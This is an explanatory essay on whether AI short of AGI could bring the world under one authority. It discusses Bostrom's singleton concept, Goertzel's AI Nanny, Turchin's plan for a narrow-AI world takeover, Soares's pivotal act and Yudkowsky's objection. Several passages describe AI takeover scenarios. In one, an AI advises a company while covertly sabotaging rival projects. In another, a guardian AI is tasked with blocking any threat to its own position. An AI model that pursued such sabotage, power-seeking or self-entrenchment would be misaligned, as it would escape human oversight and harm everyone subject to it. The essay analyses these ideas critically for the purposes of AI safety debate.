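# Could an AI system short of AGI bring the whole world under one authority, and what would a safe pause to deliberate require?

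## What a singleton is and what counts as short of AGI

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). It comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because a powerful enough AI could become such an agency, or could give that position to whoever controls it. Most of that debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A narrower question is whether a much weaker system, one short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), could also do this. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some writers hope that a limited system could hold off worse dangers long enough for humanity to decide what to do next without rushing. Others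 think the hope is confused, or dangerous in itself.

According to Bostrom, the top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It can have these powers without using them. Bostrom allows for a superintelligent machine that the people under it would hardly notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security.

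That makes a guardian AI whose only job is to stop anyone from building dangerous AI a borderline case. If nobody could dislodge it, and it could run taxation and borders but chooses not to, it is a singleton. If it can do only that job, it has at most the first power, and "singleton" fits it badly. Bostrom's readers have disagreed about such cases. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, one reader proposed counting as a singleton any agency that could merely hold evolutionary pressures in check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he was not sure what so limited a singleton would mean.

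The definition also covers very different kinds of arrangement. A world dictatorship or a dominant AI could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic in which citizens or their representatives decide what it does and any number of people and groups pursue their own ends. Bostrom also describes a case with no ruler, in which a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can detect and punish cheating, holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, Bostrom counts the whole arrangement as a singleton. He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values. The EA Forum's entry on the subject loosely describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

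A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. But several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

It isn't always obvious whether an AI holds the top position or serves whoever does. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines Google taking strategic advice from an AI. The advice strengthens the company until society can no longer stop it, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages rival projects. Google becomes the dominant world power. Sotala classes the AI as "confined but effectively in control", even though the company officially rules and the AI only advises it.

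### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesizes that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

He starts from history. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it leads to a single unit. The trend is thin evidence on its own. Every unit so far has had rivals or neighbours outside it, so a step to a unit with none would differ in kind from the earlier steps.

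His other reasons describe how a singleton could form. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind-control technology and AI would all make central control easier. An agency that got far enough ahead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its lead to stop others from catching up. Support could also build slowly if people came to believe that only a singleton can solve certain global coordination problems, such as arms races. A catastrophe might speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, for example, were each founded after a world war.

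Bostrom also names forces that work against a singleton. People may resist if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits, and wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. How far encryption can hinder such control is currently unsettled. TheZvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, American security agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) after recent advances in code-breaking.

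The hypothesis is easier to believe than it sounds, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the definition covers shared values and moral codes. Someone can accept it and still think it very unlikely that one AI, or one government with an AI, will take charge of the world this century.

### Advantage, explosion and lock-in

The more specific claim that an AI project will take charge uses the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom's book defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The usual example is the American atomic monopoly just after 1945, though it is doubtful that even this lead was large enough. A commenter on Grace's post argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that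 the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

Grace distinguishes having the advantage from forming a singleton. As one of her commenters pointed out, a government would probably decline a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and ruin, though an AI with a different attitude to risk might take it. Grace also notes that enormous capability need not give anyone an advantage. The copies of an AI program could together outproduce humanity, but if rival parties controlled different copies, the copies would not form a single strategic actor that could dominate.

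Sotala's *major strategic advantage* is a weaker notion, a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". By catastrophic he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal has this advantage, since that person could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, but they could not rule the world afterwards. An AI with only this advantage could cause great damage and still be no closer to a singleton, and Sotala expects the resulting turbulence to make coordination and long-term planning harder.

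An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI, faster than people could. In Sotala's version of the classic story, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers and uses that skill to improve itself. This loop is the usual explanation of how one project could get far ahead of all the others. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* lists an AGI that has been through an intelligence explosion as its first example of what could form a singleton. A system short of AGI would have to get its lead some other way, or start the loop and stop it before reaching AGI.

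*Lock-in* means that a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs has become very hard to reverse. A world dictatorship might, for example, have lie detectors good enough to find every conspirator before a conspiracy forms. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with this kind of security technology might be perpetually stable. A badly run state today can lose people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, but a world state would face neither pressure because it would have no neighbours. The risk of lock-in is the main reason anyone who proposes a *temporary* world authority needs to explain how it would end.

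### Three kinds of limited AI

Discussions of "limited" AI run together three quite different machines.

A narrow system does one kind of job, and it can far surpass any human at that job while remaining narrow. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, only plays chess. A commenter on Grace's post recalled a contest in which Stockfish 5 beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky by 3.5 to 0.5, even though Naroditsky had an older engine helping him.

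A broad system below AGI works across many fields and may beat the best people in several of them. But it has gaps that a competent professional doesn't have, and these can be in unexpected areas.

A capped AGI lacks those gaps. It can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled people, but its makers keep it from becoming superintelligent, for instance by preventing it from redesigning itself. Strictly speaking, it is an AGI, limited only compared with what it might have become. So an argument that a capped AGI could police the world doesn't show that a weaker machine could, and evidence that today's systems are easy to control is only weak evidence about a capped AGI.

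Claims about what limited AI could do depend on which kind of system they assume, and Sotala's discussion shows how hard the kinds are to separate. He considers a "dumb" AGI that has the abilities needed for a world takeover "and only those", and suggests looking for them in social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. But if a machine needs only those abilities, it is hard to see why it has to be an AGI, and a broad system below AGI might have them. One could reply that manipulating governments or running a long campaign takes nearly everything else a general intelligence can do. Much of the disagreement over whether limited AI could win control depends on which of these views is right. Sotala's "gradual takeover" is also hard to classify, because it begins with narrow systems running particular functions for companies and governments, and continued upgrades eventually make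 some of them general.

### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

The strongest current systems are best described as broad systems below AGI. Some prominent people disagree, and the debate resumed when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, without defining the term.

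Whether a system counts as short of AGI depends mostly on the definition. ARC Prize, a foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 gives a system unfamiliar turn-based puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores. With the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. With a harness that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. If any result supports Brockman, this one does. Yet ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The organisation's reason is that closed, deterministic puzzles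 lack the open-endedness of the real world.

OpenAI's own Charter sets a different standard for AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra looks weaker by that standard. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell from these results whether Astra meets the standard, but they don't look like those of a system that outperforms people at most jobs. Live Science adds that in independent testing Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Yet it scored 100% on a test of building software exploits, which falls under an ability on Sotala's list. Astra has the uneven abilities of a broad system below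 AGI.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world, and said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence, so critics like Marcus keep raising the standard for AGI. This objection has some force against the bet, but less against the ordinary definition, which a system fails to meet if it is worse than a skilled professional across a good range of intellectual work. Astra's results suggest that it still is.

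On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks by the 27th and the main ones succeeded, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that could not learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager does (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Driving is a poor test if the definition covers only intellectual work.

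A better objection, made in Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, is that an expert guided the work for months and an AGI would not have needed him. That doesn't quite follow, since skilled people need collaborators too. But given his role, we can't infer from AI's help with the proof that AI can do what mathematicians do.

The newest models still fall short of AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, and its researcher Noam Brown said that the model surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". The blogger TheZvi, who quotes Brown in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% that month, which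 implies that he did not think AGI had already arrived. If he is roughly right, the period in which the strongest AI falls short of AGI may be brief, leaving little time for any plan that depends on such a system.

### Four questions and the main positions

Whether limited AI could give the world a safe pause is really four questions, and a yes to one leaves the rest open.

1. Could such a system, or the people who control it, win control of the world?
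2. Could they keep that control against rivals, including rivals who go on to build AGI?
3. Could humanity use the time well?
4. Could the arrangement end, when those in charge may prefer that it didn't?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny", a limited AI that would watch over the world for a fixed time and prevent more dangerous AI. Others propose a "pivotal act", a single use of AI that ends the danger of anyone else building a catastrophic one. Critics of both proposals argue that a system strong enough to do either would be too capable to count as safe. Advocates of an international agreement want states to secure time to deliberate themselves, without putting an AI in charge. Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's post, doubts that a small group could get a decisive advantage from AI unless its abilities jumped abruptly.

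The philosopher Toby Ord would first use the time to reach "existential security", a condition in which the total risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Proponents of a "long reflection" want a stable period after that in which humanity works out what future to aim for. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, aims for "viatopia", a state of society on track to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Defenders of a pluralistic outcome would rather have several independent powers persist, none able to dictate to the rest, than trust any single authority to give up its position.

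## The case for using a limited system to take control and buy time

The best-known plan for a temporary guardian is the AI Nanny. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. The machine would hold back the Singularity, the point at which self-improving technology transforms the world faster than people can follow, until humanity had worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted and how to get it. He gives five premises:

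1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for someone who wants to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off the disasters it makes possible.
4. An AI Nanny is a much easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
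5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a claim about what is desirable. The other four are empirical, and Goertzel thinks each is likely but not certain. He concludes from all five that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea.

Goertzel argues for a temporary guardian by rejecting the alternatives. Critics of technology such as Bill Joy want to stop all dangerous research, but Goertzel expects that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil would give up only selected technologies, and Goertzel thinks government agencies are too slow and unsophisticated to enforce that. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would go straight to a vastly superhuman "Friendly AI" that keeps its good intentions however much it rewrites itself, which nobody knows how to build. The fifth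 premise rules out a permanent ban.

An argument by elimination fails if it leaves out an option, and Goertzel says little about governments restraining AI by treaty with no machine in charge. He discusses cooperation between governments mainly as a way of installing the Nanny. Elimination also doesn't show that the remaining option is a good one. The five premises don't cover how likely a Nanny is to go wrong, so someone could accept them all and still prefer the risks of going without one. Goertzel partly concedes this when he says that the Nanny needn't be absolutely safe, only better than the alternatives, but he doesn't estimate the risks on either side.

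Part of the Nanny's job is to halt dangerous technologies, so Goertzel's first premise must mean that people can't halt them without such a machine.

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presents the idea partly as a forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity, or human-level AI, will have given up trying to bring one about. Goertzel offers the Nanny as one way that could happen. He now allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently as well as one that delays it. A permanent Nanny would conflict with his fifth premise, so his 2011 argument supports only a temporary one.

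### Why the world might need a guardian

Goertzel defends his claims about destructive technology mostly by citing trends. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) states the same worry more carefully. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck. For example, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, any able science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

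Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

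The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that for some technologies one such person would be enough. Even where it would take more, he suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know the scale of the danger in advance. A new weapon that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let them kill a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of people willing to attack makes a difference only if the number needed falls in a narrow range.

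The same post also questions whether technological development has to continue. This doesn't undermine the hypothesis, which only covers what happens if development continues. But it matters to the case for taking control, since a world that could stop developing dangerous technology by other means wouldn't need a guardian.

Bostrom thinks that a general defence needs both policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can ask for an explanation or send the police or a drone. The system would also get round encryption, which Bostrom once listed among the obstacles to central control,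 because the authorities could see what people typed and what was on their screens. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He is illustrating what might soon be affordable, not estimating what the system would cost today, but the example suggests that money need not be the main obstacle.

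The AI in this example is narrow. It recognises objects and movements, and people make the decisions. So if Bostrom is right about what it would take to stop dangerous individuals, a system far short of AGI could do much of it.

States are harder to restrain, because a government that monitors its own citizens perfectly can still build whatever it likes. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give governments strong incentives to act destructively, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could even make conflict between states worse. Someone has to be able to overrule states, and he notes that, for this argument, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on the rest in an emergency would be enough. He comes close to recommending a singleton, but says only that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason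 that others may outweigh. One of those other reasons is that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Bostrom argues that a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. One could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he accepts that this creates a standing risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Supporters of an AI Nanny can make the same argument for building one before anyone is sure that it is necessary.

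### How much easier is a Nanny to build?

Goertzel's guardian is far more capable than the Panopticon requires. It would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a massive number of robots, and be connected to robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by calculating which best served an explicit set of goals.

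Several of these goals are restraints. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its instructions. It would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

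The system Goertzel proposes is an AGI by any ordinary definition. It is at least a capped AGI, and if the comparison with apes is meant seriously, it is closer to a superintelligence. Anyone who cites the proposal as evidence that a system short of AGI could guard the world has misread it.

His argument depends most on the fourth premise, that a Nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. He thinks a superintelligence is so difficult because its goals would have to survive radical self-improvement, and because nobody can be sure what something far more intelligent than people will do. A Nanny avoids much of this by staying roughly as its makers built it. Turchin (2018), in *Narrow AI Nanny*, reports a similar argument from Alex Mennen, who expects *alignment* (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to be easier without an intelligence explosion, because people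 could monitor the AI's goals more easily and its interpretation of those goals should stay closer to theirs. The premise is plausible as a comparison, since a machine's goals are easier to keep fixed when the machine itself changes little.

But the makers of a Nanny still have to get the right goals into it. To follow the rule against doing what most people would oppose, the machine would have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of. The rule also gives no protection to a minority whom the majority is happy to see harmed. Goertzel says that specifying goals precisely is a "tough problem, without a perfect solution". His safeguard is the duty to keep an open mind, but he admits that the Nanny could misinterpret that duty too. When he considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts work, he replies only "Oops"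 and offers no remedy.

Goertzel has a similar difficulty with Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. He answers that this applies to systems competing with others of about equal strength, and the Nanny would have no equals. But he also gives the Nanny an explicit duty to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to do its job, so it would protect its own position whether or not Omohundro is right about AI in general.

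The premise also depends on a guess about how AGI would arrive. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AGI into a Nanny if its architecture had explicitly stated goals, like the one he was working on. He granted that it might be harder if the designers only weakly understood how the system worked, as with a close copy of the human brain, but he expected the explicit kind to come first. So far, development has gone the other way. The strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and nobody can edit their goals as items on a list.

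Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, described the frontier of alignment research as the question "can we figure out how to point AGI at anything?" Until someone figures that out, nobody can give an AGI the goals on Goertzel's list. A Nanny may still be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, but both projects face this problem, which Goertzel hoped the Nanny would largely avoid. His plan works only if the Nanny is feasible before someone else builds something dangerous, and the fourth premise doesn't establish that.

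### Turchin's narrow alternative

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, wants a guardian that isn't an AGI. He assumes, pessimistically, that there is no way to create a safe self-improving superintelligence. If the guardian were itself superintelligent, as he believes Goertzel's AI Nanny would be, it would raise all the problems of controlling a superintelligence again.

Turchin sums up the difficulty as "AGI must exist and non-exist simultaneously." It must not exist because normal engineering standards rule out building a system that might run out of control and that its builders can't test step by step, such as a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction. But powerful AI must exist because no authority can stop everyone else from building AGI and, Turchin thinks, only global control powered by AI may be enough to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered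 pandemics.

Turchin takes this way of stating a problem from TRIZ, a Soviet method in which inventors identify a problem's central contradiction and then look for a design that avoids it. One option is to use AI only to extend human abilities, so that it never acts as a separate agent. Another is to use human minds copied into computers, which are not wholly artificial. His paper explores a third, which is to give up generality. A narrow system would get its power from huge amounts of data and the resources of the organisation that ran it, so it wouldn't need much human-like intelligence.

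This makes Turchin's the one proposal of the three that is clearly about AI short of AGI. It also changes who takes control. Under Goertzel's plan the machine itself would govern. Turchin expects a group of people to do so with the machine's help, most probably the secret service of a nuclear superpower. The plan has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage, and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
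3. Create a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", that controls every possible source of global risk, including biological threats, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or advance it slowly along some safe path.

The AI Police would identify every organisation and researcher capable of forbidden work and install monitoring tools in every such research centre. It would also look for early signs of trouble. Turchin's example is New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to identify potential offenders from their activity on social networks and then watched them more closely. Intelligence agencies already do similar work, and he thinks the main difference would be that the AI Police had no blind spots. But he worries about a blind spot at the centre, because highly centralised systems often fail to monitor themselves.

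He also notes that the second step might not prepare a group for the third. A group that won by knowing everything about its rivals could immediately use the same tools for policing. But if it won because its AI was better at nuclear strategy, it would still have to invent a way to find secret laboratories, and quickly.

The last step is the vaguest. If safe superintelligence is impossible, as Turchin assumes, the ban would have to last indefinitely. Unlike Turchin, Goertzel says what the extra time is for.

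Turchin writes that the plan is "not what we recommend" and only the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He says carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral. He would much prefer all countries to contribute peacefully to the United Nations and form a committee to prevent global risks, but he thinks this is unlikely without an obvious threat such as an approaching asteroid. He adds that the committee would also need AI Police. Yet he concludes that the narrow approach could be our only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence, and his summary calls it "dangerous but realistic".

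The dangers Turchin lists are serious enough to explain the reluctance. The plan amounts to a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that he thinks only a superintelligence could guarantee. If the attackers have overestimated their lead, they may start a world war. If they succeed, they may set up a global totalitarian government, which could become corrupt and eventually fail catastrophically. The fight against it could also lead to catastrophic terrorism. Corrupt officials might use the system for private gain, and Turchin thinks a state captured in this way makes poor strategic decisions because it mainly pursues its own survival and near-term profit.

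He adds that anyone who attempts a takeover is more likely to be motivated by nationalist or sectarian aims than by concern about superintelligence. He still expects the winners to restrict other AI projects, because they will have just seen what narrow AI can do. That may be right, but they would be protecting their power and would have little reason to use the time for open deliberation about humanity's future.

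In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) warn that the idea of using the first advanced AI to take over the world could do harm even if nobody carried it out, because it gives people a motive to militarise AI. They also give what is probably the best reason to take such plans seriously. Most work on AI safety looks for what they call local solutions, which make one particular AI safe but don't stop a careless laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous one. A global solution has to ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous, so a local success needs some way to spread, such as an international agreement or an AI that becomes the only global power. Turchin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes on five levels, from the survival of a single human up to a benevolent superintelligence that achieves more good than we can now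 describe. They put a Nanny on the fourth level, where civilisation continues in almost its present form and AI cures diseases and reduces crime.

### Acting first and deciding later

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a plan that would give the people in control less to decide. It depends on a single *pivotal act*, such as using an AI to permanently disable every computer cluster large enough to train a catastrophic one. In principle, the AI's makers could then switch it off, whereas a Nanny has to govern well for as long as it is in charge.

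The difference is smaller than it looks if the danger can come back. A commenter on Soares's essay expects that ordinary consumers will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer. If so, destroying the large clusters would only delay the danger. The act would have to leave behind something that kept preventing dangerous AI everywhere, much like a Nanny or Turchin's AI Police.

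Soares is replying to people who ask whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He agrees that, ideally, a competent international collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. Since he sees no such collaboration, he thinks the responsibility falls to whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe. But he also thinks it would be deeply wrong for them to decide how the future goes. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their moral views 2,000 years ago, and he sees no reason to think that any modern society, company or government would do much better.

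Soares proposes that the group first end the period of acute danger, and the time pressure that comes with it, before anyone makes lasting decisions about the future. It should then hand those decisions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. People who disagree about what a good future looks like could all support this, since none of them would lose the chance to argue for their own view. That gives Soares's proposal an advantage over that of Goertzel, who asks everyone to accept a detailed list of goals at the start.

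Soares is fairly optimistic about the later stages if humanity gets that far, because science has a good record on difficult problems and, without a deadline, people could study the options as long as they needed. He also argues that anyone able to solve alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to be willing to give up the power to dictate the future. He adds that the serious alignment researchers he knows are all trying to avoid imposing their own values.

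I put much less weight on these remarks about the researchers' character, because the people who solve the technical problem may not control the machine. A company's owners or a government could control it, and solving alignment would not make either more willing to give up power.

The group would also have to make some lasting decisions. It would have to ban the building of certain machines and choose who enforces the ban, and either decision could be hard to reverse.

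Soares's optimism is also conditional. He thinks the most likely outcome by far is that humanity fails at alignment and destroys itself. His plan requires an AGI that reliably does what its makers intend, so, like Goertzel's, it isn't a plan for a system short of AGI. But someone who took control by Turchin's methods could adopt the idea of deciding later, which doesn't depend on having such an AGI.

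Another reader objected that planning on a pivotal act is itself risky, and that nobody yet knows whether worldwide collaboration is feasible. The commenter who worried about home computers replied that there may be only a year, or perhaps five, between the first AI that matches top scientists at open-ended reasoning about the physical world and the point at which people can no longer keep up. He thought that was too little time to build new international institutions by slow consensus. Much of the case for acting alone depends on this estimate, because few people would choose to have a small group seize control if they had several decades to spare.

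### Why modest abilities might be enough

Someone who gained control with a limited system might not need a superintelligence soon afterwards to protect humanity and make the most of its future. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to think so, which he calls the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as Grace's post, summarises it. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if, and only if, a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton here is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and it is wise if it is patient and savvy about existential risks.

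The threshold appears to be low. Present human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

An agent's success in a contest depends on how its abilities compare with everyone else's. Bostrom accordingly says that an AI has a "superpower", such as hacking or strategy, only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A singleton has no rivals, so it can spend a thousand years on a problem that a race would force it to solve in ten, and it can leave a dangerous technology alone until it knows how to handle it. This extra time can make up for much of the intelligence it lacks, provided that nothing destroys it in the meantime.

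The size of humanity's possible future is also a reason for patience. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy humanity might eventually reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to emulate 10⁵⁸ human lives on computers. If that is even roughly right, a few centuries of caution would lose very little compared with a catastrophe that destroyed that whole future. So a limited authority could put off building a superintelligence until people understood how to do it well, without giving up the long-term future.

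But the threshold concerns an authority that already has no opponents, so it is no evidence that a limited system could defeat opponents. It also assumes that the authority is wise. Turchin's corrupt world government might have no rivals left and still ruin everything through greed or carelessness. If human intelligence is already above the threshold, humanity lacks coordination and patience. A narrow AI might help impose coordination, but whoever controlled it would have to be patient.

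## The objection that no system is both strong enough and safe enough

A guardian AI has to be strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and safe enough for its makers to switch on. Yudkowsky doesn't think any system could be both. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, he considers a "pivotal weak act". Such an act would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, but an AI too weak to be a threat could do it. He says that nobody he knows of has managed to name one, because none exists.

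He first argues that building a harmless AI achieves nothing by itself, because someone else will build a stronger one. He compares it to a sponge, which is also harmless but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Holding back doesn't work either, because GPUs, the chips that train AI, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among all the powerful actors to refrain would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

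So the AI has to do something drastic. Yudkowsky's example is burning every GPU in the world, using tiny machines that the AI would build. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required and doesn't recommend it. People can't currently do anything that drastic by themselves, because the other actors don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. The AI would therefore have to do things that its makers couldn't work out how to do, and he thinks no machine with such abilities is safe merely because it is weak. He compares such a machine to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it.

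The objection doesn't depend on a demanding standard of safety. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks safe AGI is possible in principle, and says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He worries because they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone, since nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

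The objection's weakest step is the inference from "people can't do this" to "a machine that can do it is dangerous". Sometimes people can't do a thing because nobody knows how, and sometimes only because it takes too much work. No police force could watch eight billion people, but Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would make that possible with software that only recognises objects and movements. Yudkowsky could reply that such software does nothing about governments that refuse to have their citizens watched. That is a good reply if a company is acting alone, but a much weaker one if the operator is a group of governments that can already compel most of the others.

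### Two thresholds

Let P be the capability that a system needs for its operators to take control of the world and hold it. Let D be the capability at which its makers can no longer count on stopping the system and repairing the damage if it goes wrong. A guardian with capability C is strong enough and safe enough only if P ≤ C < D, so the plan can work only if P is below D. Yudkowsky in effect claims that P is above D with the methods people actually have, but both thresholds can move.

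P depends heavily on who the operators are. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with an aligned AI of unlimited power would need no political ability, and a ruler who had already taken over the world would need no technology. The commenter thought neither extreme plausible and expected any realistic plan to need some of each, with more of one making up for less of the other. So a company would need its AI to overcome every army on Earth, while a superpower already has an army and intelligence services. A coalition of most states might need AI for little more than monitoring. The commenter also concluded that a potentially dangerous AI should be as weak as its job allows, just as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs.

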